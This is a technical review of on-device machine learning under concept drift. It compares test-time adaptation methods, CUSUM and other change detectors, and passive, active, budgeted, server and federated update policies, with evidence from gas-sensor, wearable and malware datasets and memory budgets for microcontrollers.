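However, the mean also changes when the mix of classes changes. With equal numbers of ethanol and acetone samples, the gas sensor's average reading is 12. If 90% of the samples are acetone, the average rises to 13.6 even if the sensor has not aged. A classifier that puts its boundary at the average would then mistake about a third of the acetone readings for ethanol.

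### Minimising prediction entropy

Another form of test-time adaptation makes the model more confident. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities p_c:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

With natural logarithms, the prediction entropy H is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1.79 when six classes are equally likely. TENT, a widely used method from 2021, re-estimates the normalisation statistics and uses gradient descent to adjust the normalisation layers' scale γ and shift β so that H falls. The idea is that a well-trained model is usually confident on familiar data, so changes that restore confidence may also restore accuracy.

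However, confidence is an imperfect guide. For two classes, let z be the difference between their scores and p the probability of the first class. The slope of the entropy H with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p), so gradient descent pushes z further from zero and strengthens the current prediction, whether or not it is correct. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) also note in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* that low entropy can favour confident errors.

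Neither form can follow a change in the labelling rule, because unlabelled inputs provide information only about p(x). Suppose two possible labelling rules disagree on 20% of inputs. The device receives the same inputs under both rules, so it learns the same model. On each input where the rules disagree, that model is wrong under at least one of them. Its error rate is therefore at least 10% under one of the rules.

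Sensor ageing is easier to learn without labels because it also shifts the inputs. While both gases appear, the device can detect two groups of readings rising together. If only one gas appears, the device needs a label to tell an aged sensor from a different gas.

### BoTTA: test-time adaptation with few samples

Studies of test-time adaptation usually assume plenty of data and an update with every batch. The *BoTTA* benchmark (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, April 2025) tested five methods under conditions closer to those on small devices. The device collects some unlabelled images, adapts the model once and then keeps it fixed until the next opportunity. Adapting periodically saves computation and avoids missed deadlines during prediction.

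On images with severe artificial noise, the unadapted network classified 26.9% correctly. SHOT, which trains on pseudo-labels obtained by clustering, was the best method overall. It reached 37.1% with 128 images and about 74% with 8,192. A device that takes two pictures a day would need two months to collect 128 images. TENT did not improve accuracy with up to 512. Methods are usually tested on the same images they adapted to. With 128 images, this gave SHOT 45.3% instead of 37.1%, so the usual test overstates the benefit when there are few samples.

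Missing classes were less of a problem. After adapting to images from only two of the ten classes, SHOT reached 57.4% accuracy on all ten. But when the images had a mix of corruption types, no method significantly improved accuracy, and SHOT often reduced it. With three corruptions in the same image, SHOT's accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 79.9% for a single corruption.

BoTTA also measured resource use on a Raspberry Pi 4B and a Jetson Orin Nano, both far larger than microcontrollers. On the Pi, SHOT used 8% more peak memory than prediction alone. T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier and needs no gradients, used 5% more but did not improve accuracy under severe noise. BoTTA covers only changes in the inputs, and the classes stay the same throughout.

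### Single samples and quantised models

Many devices receive one sample at a time, and statistics computed from a single sample are very noisy. *LeanTTA* (Dong, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) therefore mixes 90% of the stored training statistics with 10% from the current sample. It then measures how far this mixture is from the training statistics and, if the distance is large, moves it part of the way back. It restores the original values after each sample, which stops errors from building up but also prevents the device from gathering evidence of gradual drift.

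On corrupted images, LeanTTA raised the accuracy of an 8-bit network from 75.9% to 78.8%. On a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, it used 11.2 MB and took 0.19 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds without adaptation. TENT's accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, when it updated on one image at a time. With batches of 64 and gradual changes, the best gradient-based method reached 83%, so LeanTTA's advantage is limited to settings with little data or memory.

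Low-precision numbers make the problem worse. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026) studied vision transformers, a type of large image network. On corrupted images, accuracy was 55.6% at full precision but 28.4% with 3-bit numbers. The rounding scale stays fixed after deployment, so shifted features use the available levels poorly, and rounding errors change more predictions. The paper's method, QuAR, moves each feature's mean and spread back towards the original values before rounding, which raises 3-bit accuracy by over six points. It normally weights all past batches equally, but for continuing drift it uses a running average with a constant step size of 0.1.

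Other methods search for a correction by running the model several times. *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the number of runs per sample to two, from as many as 28 in an earlier method. Luo and colleagues run most of the network only once per image and then search for a small change to its features that lowers the entropy of the prediction. They demonstrated this on a Raspberry Pi 5.

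On microcontrollers, software usually merges each normalisation layer into the preceding convolution to save computation, which leaves no separate statistics to update. In *FORGE*, Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that re-estimating these statistics improved accuracy by 20.1 points before merging but did not improve it afterwards. FORGE solves this by storing the mean and spread of each merged layer's outputs on clean data, tracking the current values with running averages, and rescaling the outputs to match the stored values.

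Across 15 kinds of severe corruption, FORGE raised the average accuracy of an 8-bit network from 50.4% to 71.3%. TENT reached 75%, but only on the original full-precision network. On an ESP32-S3 microcontroller, FORGE added 21.9 ms and 8.3 mJ to a prediction that takes 286 ms and 122 mJ, and it needs 12 kB for its statistics. When it processes images one at a time, FORGE uses a smaller step size so that its running averages still cover about 640 images.

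FORGE slightly reduced accuracy on two mild corruptions. To prevent this, Rehan and colleagues added a check that keeps adaptation on only if it raises the model's average confidence during a trial period. On a dataset with ten classes, the check removed both losses. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, adaptation improved accuracy by 11 points but lowered confidence, so the check switched it off every time and removed the whole gain.

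## Should the device update always, only after a detected change, or be retrained elsewhere?

Every device that learns needs a rule for when to update. FORGE, for example, uses a confidence check to determine whether adaptation stays on. Passive adaptation updates the model continuously, whether or not anything has changed. Active adaptation updates the model only after a change detector signals that the distribution has shifted. The detector is a statistical test applied to a stream such as the model's errors. Hybrid adaptation updates continuously and also discards old knowledge after a signal. Alternatively, a server can retrain the model and send it back to the device.

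Small devices have no standard update policy. Of the six works on continuing drift in the survey by Pavan and colleagues, three update the model after every sample, one trains it on a buffer of recent samples, and two update it only after a detector detects a change.

### A change detector with numbers

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a detector that E. S. Page published in 1954. It collects evidence that the error rate has risen from its normal value p₀ to a higher value p₁. After each labelled prediction, the device updates a single number g:

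g ← max(0, g + s)

Here s is ln(p₁/p₀) if the prediction was wrong and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it was right. The detector signals a change when g reaches a threshold h.

In the ethanol and acetone example, the normal error rate is 2.3%. With p₁ = 10% and h = 8, each error adds 1.47 to g and each correct prediction subtracts 0.08. On average, g rises only if the error rate is above 5.3%. The table shows what happens if all readings rise by a given amount and stay there while the classifier is fixed. The waiting times are approximate.

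| Rise in readings | Error rate | Average change in g per sample | Average wait for a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | −0.046 | 100,000 samples (false alarm) |
| 0.5 units | 3.7% | −0.025 | 4,000 samples |
| 0.73 units | 5.3% | 0 | 600 samples |
| 1 unit | 8.0% | +0.042 | 160 samples |
| 3 units | 42% | +0.57 | 15 samples |

The detector reliably finds a jump of 3 units but often misses a small shift. If a humid season raises the readings by 0.5 units for 40 days and the device receives 50 labelled samples a day, the detector has only about a 40% chance of signalling before the season ends. A running mean with a step size of 0.016 would correct nearly 90% of the shift within 130 readings of each gas, or about five days.

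Steady ageing eventually triggers the detector. If the readings rise by 0.001 units with every sample of each gas, the detector typically signals after roughly 1,700 samples, when the error rate has reached about 6%. Over that period, the fixed classifier's error rate averages 3.6%, while continuous updating keeps it close to 2.3%. Lowering h to 5 would make the detector signal sooner, but it would also cause a false alarm about every 5,000 samples, and an active system discards useful data after each one.

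The choice of baseline can make slow drift even harder to detect. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (Davalas, Michail and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector called ECDD, which compares a running average of recent errors with the average error rate since the start. ECDD stores only a few numbers, but if errors increase steadily, the long-term average rises about half as much, so the difference between the two averages is only about half the actual increase.

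Detectors can also miss large changes. In the tests of *AdaptLSTM*, a model that forecasts computing workloads, the widely used detectors ADWIN and DDM never signalled, even though a sudden drift had roughly quadrupled the fixed model's error. AdaptLSTM's own detector triggered 37 updates in 300 steps, which cut total update time by 45% compared with updating at every step. The time fell by less than the number of updates because each triggered update took about 41 ms instead of 9 ms. These times were measured on a graphics processor and would differ on a microcontroller.

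### The first system on microcontrollers

In *Tiny Machine Learning for Concept Drift*, Disabato and Roveri (2021) describe their system as the first to adapt to drift on a microcontroller. It extracts features from speech commands or images with a single fixed filter from ResNet-18, a standard image network, then labels them with a nearest-neighbour classifier. For speech, the device first converts one second of audio into a spectrogram, an image of its frequencies over time. After deployment, the device updates only its store of labelled samples.

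Before deployment, a procedure called condensing removes stored samples that the classifier does not need to classify the others correctly. It kept about a third to a half of the speech samples and 60 to 82% of the images, and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

The passive variant applies the same idea over time by storing a new sample only if the classifier got it wrong. It can overwrite the oldest sample when the store is full. Outdated samples may therefore remain for a long time after a change.

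In the active variant, the store stays fixed while a separate window collects recent samples. A version of CUSUM measures accuracy over small batches and tries many possible values for the accuracy after a change. When it detects a change, it estimates when the change happened, and the device replaces the store with the samples collected since then. Keeping both the store and the window can take twice the memory of the window alone.

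The hybrid variant continuously stores misclassified samples while running CUSUM, and needs no separate window. When CUSUM signals a change, the variant deletes all samples older than the estimated change. The detector checks only for drops in accuracy, because the continuous updates are expected to increase accuracy.

Disabato and Roveri tested the variants on two, three or five speech commands and on two classes of images, with 20 runs each. Halfway through the stream, they replaced one class with another. In another speech test with two commands, they added noise instead. Every sample's label arrived right after the prediction.

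The hybrid variant recovered fastest from the class changes. It was also the most accurate, except when its store was full while the passive variant's store, which had no size limit in these tests, kept growing. A single-layer neural network that updated on every sample was the worst in almost all cases and recovered poorly with more than two classes. The noise lowered accuracy only slightly, and neither variant with a detector flagged it.

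All the changes were abrupt, so the tests do not show how the variants cope with gradual drift. The undetected noise suggests that the active variant would react late to gradual drift. The hybrid variant would at least keep storing misclassified samples.

Disabato and Roveri limited the store to 50 samples so that the system would fit on each of three boards. On the smallest board, they also reduced the audio sampling rate from 22,050 to 4,410 measurements per second.

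| | STM32H743 | STM32F767 | STM32F401 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Cortex-M7, 480 MHz | Cortex-M7, 216 MHz | Cortex-M4, 84 MHz |
| RAM | 1,024 kB | 512 kB | 96 kB |
| Memory used | 371 kB | 371 kB | 77 kB |
| Making the spectrogram | 22.9 ms | 53.8 ms | 34.6 ms |
| Computing features | 18.6 ms | 41.5 ms | 43.1 ms |
| Prediction | 2.9 ms | 4.0 ms | 4.6 ms |
| Prediction and update, worst case | 6.2 ms | 12.1 ms | 136.0 ms |

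Even the slowest case took about 0.2 seconds, well within the one second needed to record the audio. On the larger boards, the recording and its spectrogram took up 224 kB, more than the 143 kB for the stored samples. The small store reduced accuracy by 4 to 10% compared with a store of 200 samples. Adding the lower sampling rate brought the loss to 15 to 25%.

### Detecting drift without labels

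CUSUM on the error rate needs labels even when nothing changes. At Keio University, Yamada and Matsutani (2023), in *A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning*, developed a detector that works on unlabelled inputs and stores no past samples. The classifier has one small OS-ELM network per class, each trained to reproduce inputs of that class. It assigns an input to the network that reproduces it best. The detector works as follows:

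1. Before deployment, store the centroid of each class.
2. If even the best network reproduces a new input badly, start a check that lasts for W samples.
3. During the check, use each new input to update a second centroid for its predicted class.
4. After W samples, add up the distances between the old and new centroids. If the sum exceeds a threshold, signal drift.

The device then groups new inputs into clusters and retrains the networks on them, again one sample at a time.

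The main test used records of normal and malicious network traffic with one abrupt change.

| Method | Accuracy | Samples until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Quant Tree, a batch detector | 96.8% | 296 |
| SPLL, a batch detector | 96.3% | 296 |
| Keio detector, W = 100 | 96.0% | 843 |
| Keio detector, W = 1,000 | 92.5% | 1,263 |
| No detector and no updates | 83.5% | – |
| Passive updating | 65.7% | – |

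The paper's headline figure, an accuracy 3.8 to 4.3 percentage points below that of the batch methods, is for a window of 1,000 samples. With a window of 100, the gap is less than one point.

In a separate test on vibration data from cooling fans, the detector and classifier together used 69 kB of memory, compared with 619 kB for Quant Tree and 1,933 kB for SPLL. They could therefore run on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a microcontroller board with 264 kB of RAM. A prediction took 149 ms on the Pico, and the distance calculation added 11 ms.

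Passive updating did worse than no updating, but this result doesn't show that passive updating is worse in general. The passive model learned from pseudo-labels and used a forgetting factor of 0.97, which halved a sample's weight after only 23 more samples. Its accuracy was already falling before the drift.

A follow-up paper, *A Sequential Approach to Detect Drifts and Retrain Neural Networks* (Sunaga, Yamada and Matsutani, 2024), reports a smaller gap to the batch methods, at most 0.9 percentage points, on different traffic data. On fan data, the Keio detector was slightly more accurate than both batch methods. The system also detected a smooth change in artificial wave signals, which shifted by 135 degrees over 810 samples. However, a model retrained halfway through such a change learns an intermediate state and may need retraining again. The change was also large and fairly quick, so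 the test provides little evidence about ageing over months.

### Updating within a budget

Active adaptation reduces unnecessary updates but does not cap the total number. If drift triggers the detector every day, a battery sized for one update a week will run out early. In *RCCDA*, Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule for when to update that keeps average resource use within a budget.

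The rule keeps a running debt Q. If an update costs c and the budget allows an average cost of b per time step, the debt changes as follows:

Q ← max(0, Q + c − b) after an update, and Q ← max(0, Q − b) otherwise

The device updates when

V·G > c·Q + ½(c² − 2bc)

where G is the estimated benefit and V sets how much accuracy counts compared with cost. In the experiments, G was a weighted sum of two differences: the current loss minus the lowest loss so far, and the current loss minus the previous one. The rule therefore responds both to a model that has become worse over time and to a sudden deterioration.

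With c = 1 and b = 0.1, the right-hand side starts at 0.4. An update raises the debt to 0.9 and the right-hand side to 1.3, and both then fall by 0.1 with each step that has no update. Another update soon afterwards therefore needs more than three times the expected benefit that the first one needed, but nine steps without an update clear the debt. The rule needs only three stored numbers, the debt and two past losses, but calculating the losses requires labels.

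Piaseczny and colleagues prove that any excess over the update budget shrinks towards zero over time if drift is bounded and the benefit of updating is known exactly. They tested RCCDA with an estimated benefit for 250 time steps on images whose style or source changed, allowing an update in one step out of ten on average. The table compares RCCDA with updating at regular intervals and with updating after a clear rise in loss if budget remains.

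| Drift | Images: RCCDA | Images: regular | Images: loss threshold | Digits: RCCDA | Digits: regular | Digits: loss threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 72.8% | 65.1% | 67.4% | 77.6% | 69.8% | 71.9% |
| Random spikes | 73.0% | 55.3% | 58.4% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 67.3% |
| Slow change, later reversed | 72.0% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 74.6% | 72.7% | 72.8% |
| Repeated slow waves | 67.0% | 61.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% | 63.5% | 57.4% |

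RCCDA had the highest average in every row, but its lead was mostly smaller when drift was slow, and results varied by several points between runs. In the slow waves, the threshold rule did worse than regular updates because it often failed to update at all. When drift is slow, updating regularly matters more than exactly when each update happens. The experiments did not run on a microcontroller.

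### Retraining on a server

A server has enough memory to train the whole network on old and new data together. In the system of Davalas and colleagues, the device stores samples on which the model and the user repeatedly disagree, or on which the model has low confidence. It sends them to a server, where an expert labels them. The server then retrains the model on these and older samples and returns it to the device. With the error-based detector, retraining starts when the detector signals drift, when the buffer is full, or when too much time has passed without a signal. The time limit provides some protection against drift that the detector misses.

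Sending only selected samples saves labelling work but can leave out important ones. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026), a detector selected just 2.66% of the samples for experts to label. Accuracy improved substantially but did not recover fully. A likely reason is that the detector missed some samples that looked ordinary even though their correct label had changed.

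Sending data can be a serious burden for a small device. In the convolutional network example, 200 raw recordings take up 1.6 MB and the network's weights take up 82 kB. Over a slow radio link of 1 kB per second, uploading the recordings takes 27 minutes and downloading the weights takes 82 seconds. Uploading each recording's 64 features instead takes under a minute in total but, as in latent replay, limits retraining to the classifier. Raw recordings may also contain private speech or images, which a device that learns locally never has to send.

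The model on the device also goes out of date between releases. Suppose the gas sensor's readings rise by 0.025 units a day and the server sends a new model every 30 days. Even if each model is as accurate as possible on the day it arrives, the error rate climbs from 2.3% to 5.4% before the next release and averages 3.3%. If labelling, training and testing take two weeks, each model is out of date when it arrives and the average rises to 5.5%.

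Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, study how a server should allocate a limited training budget when changes are sudden. If conditions that have lasted a long time are likely to end sooner than newer ones, the best plan can be to train at full power right after a change and then stop. Otherwise, this plan may not be the best. The analysis assumes that a model does not get worse between sudden changes, so it does not apply directly to an ageing sensor.

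The strongest reason to use a server is that engineers can test a model before releasing it. With 1,000 recent labelled samples, they could reliably distinguish an error rate of 2.3% from one of 5%, and keep the old model if the new one was worse. Pavan and colleagues point out that such testing is impossible for on-device learning, because the model that will eventually run does not exist before deployment. Engineers can test the learning method on recorded data, but they cannot test every model it will produce.

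Installing a new model can also fail. Devices that harvest their energy may lose power partway through, leaving corrupted code. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* describes a system that saves its progress during an update. For a small image network, restarting after an interruption used about 2.5 mJ, compared with 67.5 mJ for an earlier method that had to receive the update again.

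Hypnos, which retrains its network on the charger, avoids the long-distance link but still has to wait until the user charges the device.

### Federated updates

In federated learning, many devices train one model together without sharing their samples. A server sends the current model to the devices, and each device trains it on its own data and returns the new weights. The server combines the weights, for example by averaging them, and starts the next round. This reduces the privacy risk and helps when each device has few samples.

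Federated learning still needs training memory on every device, because each device runs the updates itself. Each round also sends the model in both directions, which takes 164 kB per device for the example network, or 3.1 kB if only the classifier changes.

Averaging works well if drift is similar across all the devices, such as when the product they inspect changes. It can fail when sensors age differently. If half of a group's gas sensors read 3 units too high and the other half have not changed, the average boundary is 1.5 units off for every device. The error rate is then about 15%, compared with 2.3% if each device had its own boundary. The devices could share the feature extractor and each update its own classifier.

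### Which conditions favour each policy

The choice between passive and active adaptation often depends on how much computation an update takes. Updating a class prototype takes a sixth of the computation of a prediction, so waiting for a detector saves almost nothing. Training all layers of the example network takes nearly twice as much computation as a prediction, so an active or budgeted policy can save a lot. Label quality also matters, because a passive learner uses every wrong label it receives.

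| Policy | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Passive | Slow, continuing drift; cheap updates; regular and mostly correct labels |
| Active | Rare, large changes; expensive updates; long stable periods in between |
| Hybrid | Slow drift with occasional jumps, such as an ageing sensor that technicians sometimes replace |
| Budgeted | Expensive updates, a fixed energy allowance and enough labels to measure the loss |
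| Server retraining | Drift that is slow compared with the release cycle; a reliable link; data that may leave the device; serious consequences if an untested update fails |
| Federated | Many devices with similar drift, few samples each, private data and enough RAM to train |

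## How much accuracy does continuous updating recover in practice?

To measure how much accuracy continuous updating recovers, researchers have to run a fixed, a retrained and a continuously updated classifier on the same data in time order, and few studies include all three. The fullest comparisons use the 36-month gas sensor record, where updating roughly doubled the accuracy of a fixed classifier. There is less evidence for wearables and for muscle and brain signals, and very little of it comes from devices in everyday use.

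### Ageing gas sensors

The sensors in the 36-month record really aged, but in a laboratory, under operating conditions that Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta (2015) describe as tightly controlled in *Chemical gas sensor array dataset*. The researchers also paused for five months before the last batch so that contamination could build up. *Anchor PCA* (2026) notes that the mix of gases varies strongly from batch to batch. Toluene, for example, is missing altogether from batches 3 to 5. A classifier therefore has to cope with changes in the gas mix as well as changes in the sensors.

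Zhang and Zhang (2015), in *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems*, compared several ways of training on this record. The first two result columns below are for a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates classes by as wide a margin as possible. The last column is for an extreme learning machine trained on batch 1 plus 20 labelled samples from the batch being tested. With six gases, random guessing would be about 17% accurate.

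| Test batch | Months | Fixed, trained on batch 1 | Retrained on the previous batch | Batch 1 plus 20 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–10 | 74% | 74% | 88% |
| 3 | 11–13 | 61% | 88% | 97% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 51% | 90% | 83% |
| 5 | 16 | 18% | 56% | 81% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 28% | 43% | 85% |
| 7 | 21 | 29% | 84% | 72% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 20% | 92% | 78% |
| 9 | 24 and 30 | 34% | 63% | 87% |
| 10 | 36 | 34% | 23% | 57% |
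| Average | | 39% | 68% | 81% |

By month 16 the fixed model was barely better than guessing. Retraining helped on average, but the result depended heavily on the size of the previous batch. Accuracy was 84 to 92% when that batch had more than 1,200 samples, but 23 to 74% when it had fewer than 500, which reflects the noise problem of short training windows. On batch 10 the retrained model did worse than the fixed one. Batch 6 was also difficult because a fifth of its samples are toluene, and a model trained only on batch 5 has no training examples of that gas.

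The version with 20 new labels per batch did better with 625 labels in total, compared with more than 10,000 for retraining. It gave the squared error on a new sample 1,000 times the weight of the error on an old one. An ordinary extreme learning machine, trained on old and new samples without this extra weight, averaged only 58% accuracy. Collecting new labels is therefore not enough if the old samples still dominate the model.

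Some of the 81% comes from the way Zhang and Zhang chose the 20 samples. Their algorithm picks samples that lie far apart within the whole batch, which a device can do only once the batch is complete. The average also weights a batch of 161 samples the same as one of 3,600. If every sample is weighted equally, as in test-then-train evaluation, the three averages become about 38%, 59% and 76%.

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Online Sensor Drift Compensation for E-Nose Systems*, adapted the method to process samples one at a time. This version averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for a version that recalculated the model from all its data and 59 to 70% for classifiers trained only on earlier batches. Updating therefore achieved most of the accuracy gain of repeated retraining, and it needed fewer than 65 new labels in most batches.

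However, the test was easier than real use. At the start of each batch, the model had already learned from every label in the previous one. It stopped requesting labels when its accuracy reached 90%, although a device cannot measure its accuracy without labels. Ma and colleagues also shuffled the samples within each batch, which mixed measurements from months 3 to 10 and turned gradual ageing into jumps between batches.

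In a more recent comparison, *Real-Time Correction and Long-Term Drift Compensation in MOS Gas Sensor Arrays* (2025), Dong and Han found a smaller recovery. They trained a neural network on batch 1, then updated it with chunks of 50 new labelled samples mixed with old ones. The updated network classified 71% of the later samples correctly, compared with 41% for a fixed support vector machine and 52% for the best fixed model. With batches 1 and 2 as initial training data, the updated network reached 76% and the best fixed model 61%. The paper does not make clear whether they tested the network on each chunk before training on it. If they did not, its scores are too high.

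The apparent benefit of updating also depends on how good the fixed model is. In *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025) trained fixed models on the first five batches and tested them on the last five. The table gives the models' F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections and have a maximum of 1.

| Fixed classifier | Random split of all batches | First five batches, tested on the last five |
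|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Earlier ensemble designed for drift | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Automatically tuned ensemble | 0.99 | 0.76 |

The automatically tuned ensemble came from a search over many models and settings. Without any updates after training, it scored 0.16 higher than the next best model in the study. Better training before deployment may therefore provide some of the accuracy that other papers credit to updating. However, the ensemble was trained on 16 months of labelled data, which the makers of a new sensor may not have.

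The table also shows how large the effect of a random split can be: it hides almost all of the drift.

Results from updating without labels are harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues simulated a network that adapts to each gas sample using its own predictions, and it stayed more accurate than versions without this adaptation. In their main test, every stage contained one sample of each of five gases, a balance that would not occur in a factory. For the 36-month record, they report each method's results only for the gas on which it performed best, which gives little information about accuracy across all six gases.

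### Wearables, muscle signals and brain signals

A wearable device's data changes when the device gets a new user or sits differently on the body. Kang, Moosmann and colleagues (2024), in *On-Device Training Empowered Transfer Learning For Human Activity Recognition*, studied the change of user on an STM32F7 microcontroller and the parallel GAP9 chip. They froze the network's ten convolutional layers and trained only the classifier on samples from the new user.

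Accuracy improved by 17.4% for hand gestures measured through electric charge and motion, but by only 3.7% both for gestures measured with ultrasound and for gym exercises measured through body capacitance and motion. Kang and colleagues call the arrival of a new user concept drift, but it is a single change. The device could stop learning once the model has adapted, so the results do not show that it needs continuous updates.

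Pavan and colleagues likewise found that most on-device work on wearables adapts a model to one person and then treats conditions as stable. For muscle signals, the main difficulty is that the electrodes shift between sessions. The survey describes one system that learned to estimate hand movements by training on one sample at a time, with accuracy across days comparable to that of offline training. This is direct evidence that continuous updating can match retraining, although the system estimates a quantity rather than choosing between classes.

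The clearest evidence for classifiers across sessions comes from the work of Wang and colleagues described earlier, in which recalibration raised accuracy by up to 34 percentage points on brain signals but only 3 on eye movements. They trained repeatedly on the same labelled data, so a device that learns from each sample only once might recover less.

### Malware and network traffic

Malware classifiers usually run on phones or servers, but studies of them provide evidence that small-device studies lack. Each app has a date and the data cover years of real change, so researchers can test models in time order without adding artificial drift.

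*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares three of the policies, with 80 experiments on fixed models, 80 on periodic retraining and 240 in which one of three change detectors triggered retraining. Models retrained when a detector triggered it were much more accurate than fixed models and only slightly less accurate than periodically retrained ones. A detector can therefore avoid some retraining with a small loss of accuracy, at least for models that learn from batches.

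Updates do not always preserve accuracy over several years. *MARD* (2026) describes tests of CL-Malware, an Android malware detector that learns from selected new labels and its own predictions. Its accuracy still fell to 71% on apps from 2021. The paper attributes this to outdated features, which updates to the classifier could not repair. A frozen feature extractor on a microcontroller has the same weakness. The paper's own system, which analyses the intent of an app's code, kept an F1 score above 0.84 for five years. The comparison comes from the developers of the rival system, so it may understate CL-Malware's performance.

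Labels are also scarce in this field. *DRMD* (2025) cites older estimates of up to 10,000 new apps a day in the Google Play Store and about 80 manual reviews a day at an average company. At those rates, one company could label 0.8% of the apps. *CITADEL* (2025) adds that malware often changes abruptly and unpredictably, so a method that works on malware may not work on slow sensor ageing, or the reverse.

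Average accuracy can also hide new mistakes. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) explains that an update can improve overall detection while making the model misclassify samples it used to get right. If an update corrects 50 errors in 1,000 apps and introduces 20 new ones, accuracy rises by three percentage points. The 20 newly misclassified apps could all belong to one malware family that the detector previously caught.

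Updating without labels can reduce accuracy. In Yamada and Matsutani's network-traffic test, the model that continuously learned from its own predictions was less accurate than the one without updates.

### How benchmarks flatter updating

In some streams, a learner can score well without using its inputs. Suppose a sensor monitors two gases and each reading has a 5% chance of differing in class from the one before. A rule that ignores the sensor and repeats the last true label is then right 95% of the time, so an updated classifier that is 93% accurate does worse than this rule.

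Electricity, a widely used stream of power-market data, has this weakness because its successive labels are often the same. Pavan and colleagues list it among the test streams for one of the surveyed on-device learners. A classifier with a large step size can partly imitate a rule that repeats the last label, by favouring whichever class occurred most recently. It then beats a fixed model even if the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed. Comparisons on such streams should therefore report the rule's score beside those of the learners.

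This advantage depends on immediate labels. In the two-gas example, the rule's accuracy falls from 95% to 67% if the newest available label is ten readings old. Test-then-train evaluation normally supplies each label right after the prediction, which helps every updating method but not a fixed model. Botos and colleagues showed in experiments that delay also hurts learners that do use their inputs.

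Measured accuracy can also be too high when the class is related to the recording date. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) examined a different gas dataset, collected in a wind tunnel over 16 months. The gases were not recorded in random order, so the gas was related to the date, and the sensors' baseline readings also changed with the date. A classifier could therefore identify the gas from baseline readings taken before any gas was released. At least 17 publications had used this dataset as a benchmark, and the accuracies they reported are probably much too high.

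Researchers typically create artificial drift by swapping classes, adding noise or corrupting images at a chosen moment, as Disabato and Roveri did halfway through their streams. Such a change is easy to date and measure, but it favours methods that recover quickly from abrupt changes. It shows little about whether a method can adapt to a sensor that changes slightly every day.

Records of natural sensor drift are rare. Schaller and colleagues consider the 36-month gas record the only dataset that fully represents the problem in practice, so many methods have been compared on the same array of 16 sensors. Researchers can tune a method until it works on this record, which makes it less certain that the method will work on another array.

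### The missing field tests

Sensor calibration is the only real application under continuing drift among the roughly 70 on-device works that Pavan and colleagues surveyed. The two systems that do this calibrate a motion sensor and a pressure sensor, and the motion sensor data come from controlled temperature changes.

Both systems estimate a quantity, and a reference instrument can supply the correct value for the pressure sensor. A gas classifier needs someone or something to identify the gas, which is often harder. The other four works on continuing drift tested their methods on standard benchmarks. The survey therefore covers no classifier that kept learning on a small device in a real application with continuing drift.

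Results from larger computers do not show how much accuracy an embedded device would recover. Ma and colleagues ran networks with up to 1,000 hidden nodes on a workstation. The matrix for updating a 1,000-node network by recursive least squares would take 4 MB, about eight times the RAM of the largest Cortex-M devices in the earlier table. A smaller model would fit but could be less accurate on the gas record. It is also unproved that a device in the field would receive enough correct labels to recover a similar amount of accuracy.

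Pavan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the tasks researchers choose to study. Many methods are tested on image classification, but most useful applications of it are too demanding for current microcontrollers. Tasks that these devices can handle, such as sensor calibration and the analysis of body signals, lack standard benchmarks. The survey proposes testing on streams with realistic proportions of labelled and unlabelled samples, and reporting results for several stream lengths.

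In a field test, the device could also keep running the original classifier beside the updated one. A fixed linear classifier would add little to the device's memory and computation needs. The device could score both classifiers against each new label before using that label for an update.

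## How much memory does updating need, and does it stay bounded?

On a learning device, the feature extractor, sample buffer, classifier and update rule share RAM with the firmware and the rest of the application. But most of the works that Pavan and colleagues surveyed treat all of the chip's RAM as available for learning.

### A memory budget for a 256 kB board

Suppose a board with 256 kB of RAM runs the convolutional network from the earlier example, which turns each gas recording into 64 features. Gradient descent updates only the classifier, and training replays 500 stored samples to avoid forgetting. The firmware figure in the table is an assumption.

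| Item | RAM |
|---|---|
| Firmware and application | 50 kB |
| Feature extractor, working memory | 33 kB |
| Classifier, 390 weights and offsets | 1.6 kB |
| Update rule, one gradient per weight | 1.6 kB |
| Buffer, 500 samples of 64 features | 128 kB |
| Total | 214 kB |

The buffer takes up 60% of the system's 214 kB. The classifier and the update rule together take 3.2 kB, or 1.5%, so a paper that reported only these two would leave out most of the memory the system needs. According to Pavan and colleagues, papers on more efficient backpropagation usually leave out the buffer, because they only compare the resources the network and its update need with and without their optimisation.

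If the example board stored raw recordings of 8.2 kB each instead of features, it would have room for only 20. *ProDER* (2025), a system that predicts faults in power grids, reports a buffer of 363 samples at 2,456 bytes each. That buffer takes about 871 KB, more than three times the example board's RAM.

Replay can improve accuracy enough to justify this memory. In *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a buffer of 500 samples raised final accuracy on PAMAP2, a dataset of physical activities recorded with wearable sensors, by 12 percentage points over the paper's own method without replay. But replay requires the device to keep raw sensor data permanently, which can also be a privacy problem.

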